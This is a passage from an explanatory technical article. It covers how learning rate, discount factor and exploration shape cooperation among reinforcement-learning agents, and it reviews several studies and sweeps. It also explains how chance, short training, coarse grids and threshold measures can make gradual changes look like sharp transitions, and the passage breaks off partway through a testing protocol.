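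In *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, Barfuss and Meylahn (2023) separated the effect of noise from that of step size. They studied two agents with one round of memory in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, using epsilon-greedy choice and a discount factor of 0.99 in their main comparisons. Each agent's payoff was 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. In one version of the game, the payoff was 1.5 for defecting against a cooperator and −0.2 for cooperating against a defector.

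The first experiments used agents that updated their estimates with exact averages, so only the starting estimates were random. With a learning rate of 1, at most 1.6 per cent of starting strategy pairs led to mutual win-stay, lose-shift, the only equilibrium that sustains cooperation robustly. When the learning and exploration rates were both below about 0.1, 40 to 50 per cent of 250 random starting points led to this equilibrium. Outside that range, more than half of the starting points led to constant defection.

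Barfuss and Meylahn then restored the noise. The agents played a batch of 2,048 or 4,096 rounds with fixed strategies, updated their estimates from that sample, and repeated the process. With a learning rate of 0.3 and an exploration rate of 0.1, more than 80 per cent of 1,000 runs reached win-stay, lose-shift. These settings lie in the range where most noiseless learners ended up defecting.

The shares of runs in constant defection and grim trigger rose at first and then fell, while the share in win-stay, lose-shift kept rising. Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that win-stay, lose-shift withstands noise better, so runs leave the other equilibria and end up in it. They present this as a hypothesis, without a formal theory of the fluctuations.

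The noise in this experiment came from finite batches, so it does not show that raising the learning rate promotes cooperation. When Barfuss and Meylahn varied the settings, higher learning rates made learning faster but sometimes reduced cooperation, and batch size had no consistent effect. An exploration rate of 0.3 led to little cooperation. Noise favours whichever equilibrium is hardest to leave, which could be defection if the payoffs were different.

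Agents that updated after every round also came to cooperate almost always, but they needed about a million rounds, compared with about 100,000 for the batch learners. Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that some earlier studies found little cooperation because they stopped too soon or their agents explored too little.

### Single learners and neural networks

A single learner can also behave differently at different learning rates. In *The RL Perceptron*, Patel, Lee and colleagues (2023) analysed an agent that makes a series of yes-or-no decisions, each based on a weighted sum of many inputs. A hidden set of "teacher" weights defines the right answers, and in the basic version the agent earns a reward only if it gets every decision in the series right. With very many inputs, the size of the agent's weights and their overlap with the teacher's are enough to describe its progress.

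Patel and colleagues found ranges of learning rates in which learning is easy and others that they call "hybrid-hard". The size of the reward for success and the size of the penalty for failure each multiply the learning rate, so the agent in effect has a separate learning rate for each outcome. With penalties, learning can settle at a suboptimal policy, and it slows down near the settings where such policies first appear. The agent learns alone, so this kind of transition does not require interaction between agents.

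This model is a neural network with only one layer, and the agent's decisions do not affect what it sees next. Patel and colleagues also trained agents on the video games Pong and Bossfight, but used them to test a different prediction, a trade-off between speed and accuracy.

The theorems about cycles and chaos cover agents that keep one probability per action and see the average cost of every action. They don't cover deep networks that learn together, for which the evidence comes from experiments, such as Barnett and Burden's results for neighbouring cells. Near a resting point, plain gradient descent on a network still has to keep the learning rate times the steepness below 2. But the steepness depends on the weights and on what the other agents are doing, so we can't calculate the limit on the learning rate directly from the payoffs, as we can in the two-road game.

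Most developers of deep learning systems use adaptive optimisers, which change the calculation again. Adam, the best known, divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size. With Adam, multiplying every reward by ten barely changes a policy network's steps, whereas in the two-road game it would multiply *a* by ten. Adam can still overshoot, because its steps do not shrink in proportion to the gradient.

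PPO's limit on policy changes should help with large swings, such as the one between 22 and 78 per cent, but probably not with small ones. The limit has no effect close to an equilibrium, so an unstable equilibrium would stay unstable and the agents might settle into a smaller cycle around it.

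## When an apparent jump comes from chance, short training or a coarse grid

In the two-road game, a formula gives the learning rate at which the equilibrium becomes unstable. There is no such formula for most trained agents, so researchers rely on heat maps of how agents behaved after training with each combination of settings. A heat map can show a sharp edge or an isolated region where there is no bifurcation, because of chance, short training, a coarse grid or a measure with a threshold. Each of these causes needs a different check.

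### Chance

When cooperation and defection are both attractors, two runs with the same settings can end differently. The probability of ending in cooperation may change smoothly as a setting varies, but a single run shows only cooperation or defection.

Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA*, calculated this probability for a small version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each agent observes only whether both players cooperated in the previous round. For a range of values of the discount factor γ, grim trigger and constant defection are both equilibria. After each batch of rounds, the agents move their estimates part of the way towards newly learned values. The size of this step, called the policy learning rate, changes the odds of reaching each equilibrium but not which equilibria exist.

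Suppose one agent starts with grim trigger and the other with constant defection. Each would do better by copying the other, so the outcome depends on who switches first. If the policy learning rate is 1, the odds are even. If it is very low, the agent with more to gain from switching usually goes first. For payoffs of 1, 0.7, 0.2 and 0 and an exploration rate of 0.1, the formulas give these probabilities for very slow learners:

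| Discount factor γ | 0.43 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of ending in cooperation | 1% | 23% | 61% | 85% | 94% |

Both equilibria exist at all five values of γ, so there is no bifurcation between those values. But if many experimenters each trained one pair at each of the last four values, about one in fourteen would find defection at 0.6 and cooperation at the other three, which would look like an isolated region of cooperation at 0.5. Slower learning lowers the chance of cooperation from 50 to 23 per cent at γ = 0.5 but raises it from 50 to 85 per cent at γ = 0.75. Martucci and colleagues ran 2,000 simulations per setting, and the results matched the formula well when learning was slow.

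Researchers see the same pattern when they vary the size of a language model. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models from hundreds of seeds to add numbers, then tested them on longer numbers than those in training. At many sizes the runs fell into two clusters, one that succeeded and one that failed. The most common result jumped at a certain size, although the share of successful runs rose gradually. With one run per size, some seeds produced a sudden breakthrough and others a steady improvement.

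These models also had a real threshold at three layers, where successful runs first appeared quite abruptly, but most runs succeeded only at larger sizes. Similarly, when learners play games, a cooperative attractor can appear at one setting while most runs reach it only at another. Finding the setting where the attractor first appears takes many runs per setting.

### How many islands to expect by luck

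Chance can produce isolated regions even when the settings make no difference. Suppose a map has 10 rows and 10 columns, with one run per cell, and every run has a 5 per cent chance of ending in cooperation. The map has 64 cells away from the edge, each with four neighbours that share a side with it. The probability that all four neighbours defect is 0.95⁴, or about 0.81, so the expected number of these cells that are cooperative and have defectors on every side is 64 × 0.05 × 0.81, or about 2.6. About 94 per cent of such maps would contain at least one.

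The few cooperative cells that Barnett and Burden found could be luck of this kind. The calculation assumes that the cells are independent, but if every cell uses the same seed, neighbouring cells start with the same weights, and one lucky start could make a whole block cooperative.

Researchers can check whether the jump came from chance by training new agents, with new seeds, in the cooperative cell and its neighbours. If the true chance of cooperation in a cell is 5 per cent per run, the chance that agents cooperate in at least three of five new runs is about 1 in 900. The original run should not count, because its result is the reason for testing that cell.

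More runs also make the whole map more reliable. If the true share of runs that end in cooperation is p, the standard error of an estimate from n runs is √(p(1 − p)/n), so halving the error takes four times as many runs. The last column of the table gives the highest true share at which there would still be a 5 per cent chance of seeing no cooperation in any of the n runs.

| Runs per cell | Standard error at a true rate of 50% | Standard error at a true rate of 5% | Highest plausible rate if no run cooperates |
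|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22 points | 10 points | 45% |
| 20 | 11 points | 5 points | 14% |
| 100 | 5 points | 2 points | 3% |

Five defecting runs are therefore weak evidence that a cell never produces cooperation. Comparing two cells is harder because both estimates are uncertain. If the true rates are 60 and 40 per cent, the estimate of the 20-point difference has a standard error of 31 points with 5 runs per cell, 15 with 20 and 7 with 100.

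Experimenters can also look for coexisting attractors by deliberately varying the starting point. *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* started pairs of learners from 16 combinations of Q-tables. Mutual cooperation was the only stable outcome when the temptation to defect was 0.1, and mutual defection was the only one at 0.4. At 0.2 and 0.3 the outcome depended on the start, so single runs from random starts would have given mixed results.

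### Short training

Agents can behave the same way for a long time without having settled. Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025), in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, studied two Q-learners without memory in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They used softmax choice with a temperature of 1, a learning rate of 0.01 and a discount factor γ of 0.8. In one run, the agents started with cooperation probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 and soon seemed to have learned to cooperate. After about two million rounds, cooperation broke down, and the agents eventually began to oscillate permanently.

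The agents cooperated for a long time because an agent that almost always cooperates hardly ever corrects its estimate for defecting, not because cooperation was an attractor. This phase did not occur when their initial estimates were high rather than near zero. Changing the initial estimates is therefore one way to test whether cooperation is stable.

The same game has a real bifurcation at a γ of about 0.75. Below it, agents eventually settle into cooperating 23 per cent of the time, and above it nearly all of them oscillate. A map drawn after 100,000 rounds could miss this boundary and show a region of cooperation that does not last.

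*Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (Xu and Zhao, 2026) studies Q-learners without memory in a class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma and price competition in which the cheaper seller wins the whole market. It proves that agents that never explore can get stuck charging any price, as long as both charge the same one. If they keep exploring at a very low rate, they spend almost all their time at the Nash equilibrium in the long run. In simulations of the prisoner's dilemma, this happened even when the payoff for defecting against a cooperator was only 1.07, compared with 1 for cooperating.

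Getting there can take an extremely long time because exploration can both lower and raise prices. When one seller tries a slightly lower price, it wins the market, and the two start to undercut each other. But sellers also try prices that are too low to be worthwhile. Each Q-learning update adds the discounted value of the seller's best price, so the estimate for a bad price can end up too high. When the seller later acts on this estimate, it earns less than expected and goes back to a higher price. Undercutting lowers the inflated estimates, but further exploration raises them again.

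Xu and Zhao model this as a random walk, in which each exploration moves the pair one step towards the Nash equilibrium, moves it one step away, or leaves it in place. Suppose the equilibrium is 50 steps away. If 26 per cent of explorations move the pair closer and 24 per cent move it further away, their formula gives an average of about 1,900 explorations to reach the equilibrium. If the percentages are swapped, the average is about 32,000. The average grows roughly in proportion to the distance when steps towards the equilibrium are more common, and exponentially when steps away are more common.

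A higher discount factor γ makes the walk longer and steps away from the equilibrium more common, so the time needed to reach the Nash equilibrium grows faster than exponentially as γ rises. Lowering the learning rate also lengthens the walk but makes steps away from the equilibrium less common, so it can increase or reduce the time. In simulations with 100 prices and a γ of 0.75, lowering the learning rate first increased the time, then sharply reduced it, then increased it again. At a γ of 0.5 or 0.25, lowering it always increased the time.

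The result at 0.75 means that a fixed training length alone could create an isolated region. The sellers would reach competitive prices at high learning rates and again in a lower range, with collusion on both sides of that range. With enough training, they would reach competitive prices at all these learning rates.

A fixed training length can also make a gradual change look abrupt. Suppose that collusion breaks down at a constant rate over time. If it lasts on average a third as long as training, 5 per cent of pairs will still be colluding at the end. If it lasts on average three times as long as training, 72 per cent will. When the average duration of collusion grows exponentially or faster, a modest change in γ can move a cell from one case to the other.

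Researchers can check whether short training caused an apparent jump by training much longer, say ten times as long, and seeing whether the boundary moves. Longer training may sharpen a real boundary, since learners slow down near it, but should not keep shifting it. Slow learners may also need longer runs for a fair comparison. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, Xu and Zhao made the number of rounds inversely proportional to the learning rate times the exploration rate, which gave 100,000 rounds at a learning rate of 0.05 and an exploration rate of 0.1, and 10 billion at 0.005 and 0.00001.

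Barnett and Burden trained all their pairs of PPO agents for the same number of rounds. The cooperative pair had a tenth of the neighbouring pair's learning rate, so it may simply have been at an earlier stage of learning. Meylahn and Schäfer's predicted boundary for Q-learners with one round of memory is another reason to suspect this, because it does not depend on the learning rate. If they are right, a boundary between two low learning rates would suggest that those agents had not finished learning.

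Training length matters for single agents too. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. The cheese was often in the top-left corner and otherwise at a random location. The mouse typically learned in stages, with long plateaus between them. It first moved up or left at random, then headed for the corner, picking up the cheese only if it was on the way, and finally went straight to the cheese.

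Elliott and colleagues compared γ values of 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99, with 14 or 15 seeds for each combination of γ and cheese placement. The best policy is the same for every γ between 0 and 1, but at higher values the mouse took longer to reach the second stage, if it reached it at all. In some combinations it went directly to the third stage. A likely reason is that ten wasted steps cut the reward by 26 per cent at a γ of 0.97 but by only 10 per cent at 0.99, so a mouse with a high γ gains less from a shorter path.

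If a researcher stopped all the runs at the same point in training, the mice could have quite different strategies on either side of some value of γ. In one run with γ = 0.98, the mouse would not have learned to seek the cheese wherever it was if training had stopped after 2,000 updates.

### Coarse grids

Researchers usually space learning rates logarithmically, so that each value is a fixed multiple of the one before. This lets a few values cover several powers of ten, but it leaves wide gaps between them. Suppose the share of cooperative runs falls smoothly from 90 to 10 per cent as the learning rate rises from one millionth to one hundred-thousandth. If the grid includes only those two values, the change looks abrupt. Adding eight values between them, each 29 per cent higher than the last, would show that the change is gradual.

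Whether a change is small depends on the setting. An agent with discount factor γ takes roughly 1/(1 − γ) rounds into account. Raising γ from 0.5 to 0.59 increases this number from 2 to 2.4, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 increases it from 10 to 100, so an evenly spaced grid of γ values is much coarser near 1. Raising the exploration rate from 0.01 to 0.02 adds only one percentage point but doubles the number of accidental defections.

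Temperature changes are naturally measured as percentages. In the first stag hunt, a 3 per cent rise almost ended stag hunting, which is clearly a sharp transition. A shift in behaviour after a tenfold change in the learning rate is much weaker evidence of one.

A coarse grid can also make one connected region look like several. Suppose agents cooperate only if the learning rate divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor, is within 20 per cent of 10⁻⁵. On a full map, the cooperative settings form one narrow diagonal band. But a grid with learning rates of 10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ and discount factors of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99 has only three cells inside the band. None of them touches another, so the grid shows three separate cooperative regions.

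To find out how sharp an edge is, an experimenter can test the setting halfway between the cells on either side of it, using a logarithmic scale for learning rates, then repeat the process in whichever half contains the change. Five rounds narrow a tenfold gap to about 7 per cent. Each new setting needs enough seeds to give a reliable rate, and the method finds only one edge even if behaviour changes back and forth several times within the gap. To test whether an island is really separate, the experimenter has to fill in the cells around it, including the diagonal ones.

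### Measures with a threshold

A gradual change in an agent's estimates can abruptly change what it does. Suppose that changing a setting raises the estimated advantage of defecting from −0.01 to 0.01. An agent that always takes the higher-rated action switches from cooperating to defecting. An epsilon-greedy agent that picks between the two actions at random 10 per cent of the time goes from cooperating 95 per cent of the time to 5 per cent. A softmax agent with a temperature of 1 barely changes, going from just above 50 per cent cooperation to just below. Plots can also make a small change look abrupt. If researchers colour a cell as cooperative whenever more than half the runs cooperate, 51 and 49 per cent get different colours.

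Plotting the action probabilities, or the difference between the estimates, instead of the chosen action shows whether the jump comes from the threshold. It does if the difference passes smoothly through zero. If the difference also jumps, the threshold alone doesn't explain the change.

With two learners, crossing zero can cause such a leap because the partner reacts. In Martucci and colleagues' game at a γ of 0.75, an agent facing grim trigger learns that, after a round of mutual cooperation, cooperating is worth 0.69 more than defecting. Against a constant defector, it learns that defecting is worth 0.21 more. If the difference between one agent's estimates crosses zero and it switches from grim trigger to defection, its partner's estimates start moving towards those learned against a constant defector, and the partner may switch too. A smoother measure would not remove this jump, because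 the threshold is part of how the agents learn.

Sceptics similarly attribute sudden improvements in language models to all-or-nothing scoring, in which an answer counts only if every digit is right. When Zhao and colleagues rescored their addition models with a continuous measure of error, the runs still fell into two clusters. The same was true when they retrained a larger model 80 times, each time with different random weights in its last layers, and tested it on multiple-choice questions.

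### When the cause matters to a user

Whatever its cause, a jump is real for someone who trains one pair of agents, stops after a fixed number of rounds and puts them to use, because the agents will behave as they did when training stopped. Customers of Xu and Zhao's sellers would pay collusive prices for as long as the collusion lasted, which at some settings was longer than Xu and Zhao could simulate.

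The cause affects what the user should do. If cooperation in a cell was due to chance, retraining with the same settings and a new seed is as risky as moving to the next cell. Choosing settings carefully won't help, so the user has to test each trained pair. If the cause was short training, it matters whether the agents keep learning in use. Goll and colleagues' agents would have kept cooperating if their learning had stopped after a million rounds, but if it had continued, they would have stopped cooperating about a million rounds later.

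## How sensitivity is measured and what large sweeps find

Testing a trained pair of agents shows only how that pair behaves. To choose an algorithm or a safe range of settings, researchers usually run a sweep, in which they train agents at many combinations of settings and compare the results. They then summarise the sweep with a score or study how the agents' parameters moved during training. The scores are a good measure of how much tuning an algorithm needs, but a poor way to detect abrupt changes in behaviour.

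### Scores built on sweeps

At the NeurIPS conference in 2024, Adkins, Bowling and White, in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a score for how heavily an algorithm relies on retuning for each task. Rewards in different tasks have different scales, so they first convert each result:

normalised score = (p − p₅) / (p₉₅ − p₅)

Here p is the average reward that agents with a given combination of settings collect during training, and p₅ and p₉₅ are the 5th and 95th percentiles of all results on that task. A score near 0 is among the worst results and a score near 1 is among the best. The sensitivity Φ is then

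Φ = (average of the best scores on each task) − (best average score of any one combination)

Suppose a sweep covers three learning rates and two tasks:

| Learning rate | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.0003 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.001 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Tuning the learning rate separately for each task gives scores of 1.0 and 0.9, an average of 0.95. The best single learning rate for both tasks averages 0.7, so the sensitivity is the difference, 0.25.

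Adkins and colleagues applied the method to versions of PPO that control simulated robots, in a study of more than 4.3 million training runs. The versions that performed better after tuning were also more sensitive. Some apparent progress in algorithms may therefore come from relying more on tuning.

Φ can't reveal a cliff, because it depends only on the best scores. If agents failed both tasks at a learning rate of 0.00011, right next to the best value for task 1, adding that result to the table would leave Φ at 0.25, apart from any small shift in the percentiles. With only one task, Φ is always zero, however sharply scores change between settings.

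Functional ANOVA, short for analysis of variance, is a way to find out which settings matter. It divides the variance of a score across the sweep into a share for each setting alone and further shares for combinations of settings. Suppose agents cooperate only when the learning rate is low and the discount factor γ is high:

| Cooperation rate | Low γ | High γ |
|---|---|---|
| Low learning rate | 0 | 1 |
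| High learning rate | 0 | 0 |

The four values have a mean of 0.25 and a variance of 0.1875. Averaged over γ, cooperation is 0.5 at the low learning rate and 0 at the high one. These two averages have a variance of 0.0625, so the learning rate alone accounts for a third of the total variance. By the same calculation, γ accounts for another third. The remaining third comes from their interaction, since each setting makes a difference only when the other has the right value. In larger sweeps, researchers usually fit a statistical model to the results first and calculate the shares from its predictions.

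These shares of variance can hide an abrupt change in a narrow range of settings. Suppose the cooperation rate rises evenly from 0 to 1 as γ goes from its lowest to its highest value, except in a band covering 1 per cent of the learning rates, where the learners never cooperate. The learning rate then accounts for only about 3 per cent of the variance and γ for 96 per cent, although moving into the band ends cooperation completely. The shares also do not distinguish sudden changes from gradual ones. If only the learning rate matters, it accounts for all the variance whether cooperation declines over the whole range or disappears between two neighbouring values.

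Researchers usually apply both methods to reward, which is another limitation. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent that always exploits its partner gets 5 per round and the partner gets 0, so the pair averages 2.5. Two agents that take turns exploiting each other also average 2.5, so a sweep scored by average reward would show no difference between the two cases. Functional ANOVA works equally well on a cooperation rate, but Φ can use one only if more cooperation always counts as better.

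An early sweep of deep multi-agent learners, by Leibo and colleagues in 2017, did measure how the agents behaved. In one game, two agents gathered apples and could each fire a beam that temporarily removed the other from play. In the second, two wolves hunted prey and received more reward if they caught it together. Agents with a higher discount factor behaved less cooperatively in both games, in the apple game probably because the benefit of removing a rival comes only later. Larger networks made agents more aggressive towards each other in the apple game but more cooperative in the hunt, so the effect of a setting on behavior can reverse from one game to another.

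### Following the parameters during training

In matching pennies, one player's gain is always the other's loss, so their total reward is zero whether they settle down or cycle forever. Rudd-Jones and colleagues detect such differences by tracking the agents' parameters through training. They discard an initial period and describe the rest of the path with four diagnostics.

The stationary distribution shows how much time the parameters spend in each region in the long run. A tight cluster suggests a fixed point, and a ring suggests a cycle. Rudd-Jones and colleagues measure the spread by squaring the entries of the parameters' covariance matrix, adding them up and taking the square root. For a single parameter, this is its variance.

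The Lyapunov exponent measures how quickly two nearby paths separate. If their distance goes from d₀ to d over h updates, where h is large, the exponent is about (1/h) ln(d/d₀). In the two-road game with identical roads and a = 7, each day multiplies the size of a small deviation by 0.75, so the exponent is ln 0.75, or −0.29. At a = 8, where the equilibrium loses stability, the exponent is zero.

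Rudd-Jones and colleagues take a negative exponent to indicate a fixed point, a value near zero a cycle or neutral stability, and a positive one chaos. This rule can fail when learners take large steps. At a = 9, the share of drivers on the first road alternates between 22 and 78 per cent. The exponent along this stable two-day cycle is about −0.57, so the rule would classify it as a fixed point.

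A recurrence plot has training time on both axes and a dot wherever the parameters at the two times nearly match. Diagonal lines mean the agents are retracing an earlier part of their path, and evenly spaced diagonals indicate a cycle. Scattered dots suggest noise or chaos. Rudd-Jones and colleagues set the threshold for a match so that a chosen share of all pairs of times, such as 8 per cent, counts as matching. Because this fixes the share of dots, the plot doesn't show how large the movement is, and agents that barely move around a fixed point produce as many dots as agents that swing widely.

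The correlation dimension describes how the points on the path fill space. Let C(r) be the share of pairs of points that lie within a distance r of each other. For small r, C(r) grows in proportion to a power of r, and the exponent is the dimension. Doubling r doubles C(r) along a loop, so the dimension is 1, and quadruples it on a filled surface, so the dimension is 2. If all the points coincide, C(r) is 1 at every r, so the dimension is 0. Rudd-Jones and colleagues take a dimension near 0 as a fixed point, near 1 as a cycle, and a fractional value above 1 as a sign of chaos.

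The study trained deep Q-networks with eight seeds in each of five games. In one game, Simple Spread, three agents try to cover different landmarks without colliding. The ranges in the table are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Game | Correlation dimension | Lyapunov exponent | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.438 ± 0.042 | about 0 | 0.102 ± 0.041 |
| Simple Spread | 0.441 ± 0.064 | about 0 | 0.956 ± 0.015 |
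| Stag hunt | 0.628 ± 0.050 | about 0 | 0.553 ± 0.068 |
| Chicken | 0.760 ± 0.034 | about 0 | 0.118 ± 0.022 |
| Matching pennies | 1.154 ± 0.075 | 0.039 ± 0.002 | 2.351 ± 0.103 |

### How far to trust the readings

Rudd-Jones and colleagues interpret the prisoner's dilemma result as a stable fixed point, treating its dimension of 0.438 as roughly zero. Yet they interpret Simple Spread, which has an almost identical dimension of 0.441, as a cycle kept going by noise. The dimensions don't justify treating the two games differently, though the difference in spread may. They also describe the recurrence plot for the prisoner's dilemma as showing a regular, repeating path, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed point.

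A dimension of 0.44 means that doubling r raises the share of close pairs by 36 per cent. This value fits none of the three categories, and noise makes it harder to explain. If two parameters jitter around a fixed point, their values form a cloud, and at distances smaller than the jitter the cloud has a dimension of 2, not 0. The dimension may be 0.44 because the parameters were still converging, so that their values bunched together towards the end of the run.

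In matching pennies, the exponent is positive and the dimension is above 1, even at the lower end of its confidence interval. By the stated criteria this is chaos, but Rudd-Jones and colleagues call it cyclical. They may well be right, since noise around a cycle can raise both numbers. They estimate the exponent by finding moments when the parameters were almost the same and measuring how quickly the paths from those moments diverge. Noise makes such paths diverge even if the agents would settle down without it. A better test for chaos would be to train two copies with the same random numbers and slightly different starting parameters, so that noise affects both in the same way.

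Comparing the spread across games is also risky because the parameters can be on different scales. The value of 2.351 cannot be the spread of each agent's probability of choosing one action, since that could not exceed 0.5. For agents with epsilon-greedy choice, the plotted parameters are around 100 in the prisoner's dilemma but between 1 and 5 in matching pennies. A researcher can use the spread to compare settings within one game, but would need to rescale the parameters before comparing games.

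The payoff table for the prisoner's dilemma seems to have its labels swapped. Both players get 1 when both choose "C" and 3 when both choose "D", and a player who chooses "C" against "D" gets 5, so "C" is defection. This does not affect the diagnostics, which do not depend on action names. In the stag hunt, each player gets 4 if both hunt stag, 3 if both hunt hare and 0 otherwise. Against a partner who picks at random, stag earns 2 on average and hare earns 1.5, yet Rudd-Jones and colleagues call hare the risk-dominant choice.

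They also varied two settings in matching pennies. They report that cycling became weaker as the discount factor γ approached 1, but their recurrence plots, each from a single run, suggest the opposite. With a final exploration rate of 0.05, the cycle is clear at γ = 0.99 and more blurred at γ = 0.5.

In the other sweep, exploration started at 0.9 and decayed to a final value between 0 and about 0.5. Rudd-Jones and colleagues report that the agents reached a fixed point when exploration ended completely, cycled when a little remained, and showed less structure when it stayed high. They say that the dimension goes to zero for the fixed point, but the scale on their plot has marks only from 0.6 to 1. The sweep shows that exploration changes the long-run pattern, but it does not clearly show what kind of attractor each setting produces.

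Rudd-Jones and colleagues suggest using the diagnostics to steer training towards stable behaviour. But stable behaviour is not always desirable, since mutual defection can be as stable as cooperation.

### A sharp map of a different kind

*Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yamaguchi, 2025) maps sharp boundaries between coordinated and uncoordinated behaviour as the size of a square grid and the density of agents on it vary. Both are features of the task, and the learning rate and γ were the same throughout. The map is therefore not direct evidence about sensitivity to hyperparameters, but it shows how a method of analysis can create boundaries.

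Yamaguchi trained agents that share a single DQN and all try to reach the same goal. He tested 19 combinations of grid size and density, with 50 seeds each, and measured success rate and stability. The success rate is the share of test episodes in which every agent reaches the goal. The stability index is 1 minus the ratio of the variance of the learning errors during training to the largest such variance among the combinations. Small, sparse grids had high success and stability, and the success rate fell sharply towards zero as density increased.

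Part of that fall may come from the success rate, which counts an episode as a success only if every agent reaches the goal. The number of agents ranges from 2 to 288. If each agent independently reached the goal 95 per cent of the time, all of them would reach it in 90 per cent of episodes with 2 agents, 66 per cent with 8 and 19 per cent with 32. The rule for ending an episode may also contribute. Each agent earns 1 for arriving, minus a small penalty per step, and the episode ends when the total reward reaches 80 per cent of the number of agents. If test episodes end in the same way, a large group could fail because the episode stopped before the last few agents arrived.

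Yamaguchi then set a threshold for each score at the 60th percentile of the 19 results, and calculated how far each combination lay from the point where both scores equal their thresholds. Two contour lines where this distance is about 0.4 form what Yamaguchi calls a double "instability ridge", with fragile coordination between them. But two lines like these would appear on any map where the scores fall gradually from well above their thresholds to well below. With only four grid sizes and densities that double at each step, the map is too coarse to show how sharp the change is.

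The explanation for the ridge is also uncertain. Yamaguchi attributes the ridge to agents that keep changing one another's learning environment, and measures this by the variance of learning errors. In the main results, stability falls as the grid grows, but according to the appendix, the error variance is larger on small grids, which would make them less stable.

Changing what the agents observe can remove a whole region from a map. When Yamaguchi removed the label that identified which agent the shared network was controlling, the success rate became flat across densities and the coordinated region disappeared.

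### Large effects in cooperative tasks

The largest of these sweeps of multi-agent learners, *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025), found some very large effects. It reports 82,620 experiments on tasks such as controlling robot hands, drone swarms, traffic and the voltage in power grids. The researchers varied 15 hyperparameters, counting design choices such as the type of network. By their count, they trained learners with 34 versions of the settings on 18 tasks with 5 seeds, and tested each trained group under 27 conditions. The 82,620 experiments are therefore tests of only 3,060 trained groups.

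All the agents in a task share the same reward, so no agent gains by defecting. "Cooperation" here means the reward the group earns under normal conditions. Robustness is the reward it earns while something interferes with its observations, actions or environment, and resilience is the reward it earns after the disturbance ends.

Changing a single setting altered cooperation by up to 190 per cent, robustness by up to 1,123 per cent and resilience by up to 1,058 per cent. These percentages are relative to how much the default settings improve on untrained agents, so they can be very large when that improvement is small. For example, if untrained agents score 100, the default settings raise this to 102 and another setting raises it to 124, the 22-point difference is 1,100 per cent of the default's improvement. If the two trained scores were 150 and 172, the same difference would be 44 per cent.

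The steps between settings were also large. The learning rate took only three values, each ten times the last, and γ was 0.9, 0.95 or 0.99. Settings mattered a great deal, and in 9 of the 18 tasks they mattered more than the choice of algorithm, but the results don't show whether performance changes abruptly between neighbouring values.

Li and colleagues changed one setting at a time from a common default, which can miss behavior that appears only when two settings change together. In the functional ANOVA example above, agents cooperate only with a low learning rate and a high γ. A researcher who started from a high learning rate and a low γ, and changed either one alone, would never see cooperation.

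The best value of a setting often depended on the task, and Φ measures this kind of dependence. In additional tests on standard benchmarks, giving each agent its own network instead of a shared one raised the reward by 47 per cent when six agents controlled the joints of a simulated running robot, but lowered it by 38 per cent in a small battle from the video game StarCraft.

Robustness and resilience kept changing after the reward under normal conditions had levelled off, so a flat reward curve is weak evidence that behaviour has settled. Groups that earned more under normal conditions tended to do better under mild disturbances, but this relationship weakened as the disturbances became more severe.

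### Results that held up or changed gradually

Some results barely depend on the exact settings. In *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bachrach, Everett and colleagues (2020) trained groups of five agents to form teams and agree on how to split a reward. Each agent has a weight, and a team can claim the reward only if its weights add up to a required total. In one game, agents take turns proposing a team and a split, and the deal goes through if every proposed member accepts.

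The learners earned more than bots that followed hand-written rules. A learner in a group of five learners earned 20.3 per cent of the available reward on average, while a bot that demanded a share in proportion to its weight earned 17.8 per cent when it took a learner's place. The advantage remained statistically significant when Bachrach and colleagues changed the learning rate, the size of the network's layers, the amount of training and a parameter called λ by 25 per cent in either direction. They call λ a discount factor, but in their algorithm it controls how far back an agent spreads credit for a reward, so the test did not cover the actual discount factor, γ.

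The learners ranked the same against the bots after these changes, but they may have behaved differently. Five learners who nearly always reach a deal will average about a fifth of the reward each, however unequally they split it, so the comparison would look almost the same if a change in settings led one agent to take most of the reward or led different teams to form. Testing whether their behavior was stable would require comparing the teams and splits directly.

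Cooperation can also decline gradually. In the sweep where 900 agents shared one DQN, *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* reports that cooperation fell continuously as exploration during training increased. But each point is an average over 30 seeds, which could hide abrupt collapses in individual runs.

Another result from the same sweep makes a gradual change more plausible. As exploration increased, the estimated difference in value between cooperating and defecting shrank towards zero. During testing, the agents stopped learning and chose actions by softmax at T = 0.1. At that temperature, an agent picks the higher-valued action only about 52 per cent of the time when the values differ by 0.01. The agents with the most exploration may therefore have been choosing almost at random rather than having learned to defect.

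Here too, whether exploration had a large effect on cooperation depended on what the agents observed. When the network also received the current exploration level and training progress as inputs, cooperation no longer fell as exploration increased.

### A protocol for locating a boundary

A researcher who suspects a jump can test it in stages, each ruling out a simpler explanation. For example, in Barnett and Burden's two neighbouring PPO cells at γ = 0.9, a pair with a learning rate of 0.000001 cooperated, while a pair with a rate of 0.00001 mostly defected.

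1. Choose a measure of conduct before training. For these agents, it could be the share of rounds in which both cooperate when the trained pair plays, with 80 per cent or more counting as cooperation. Record the action probabilities as well, in case the threshold itself creates a jump.

2. Train about 20 new pairs in each cell, with new seeds. If similar shares of pairs cooperate in both cells, the original difference was probably due to chance.

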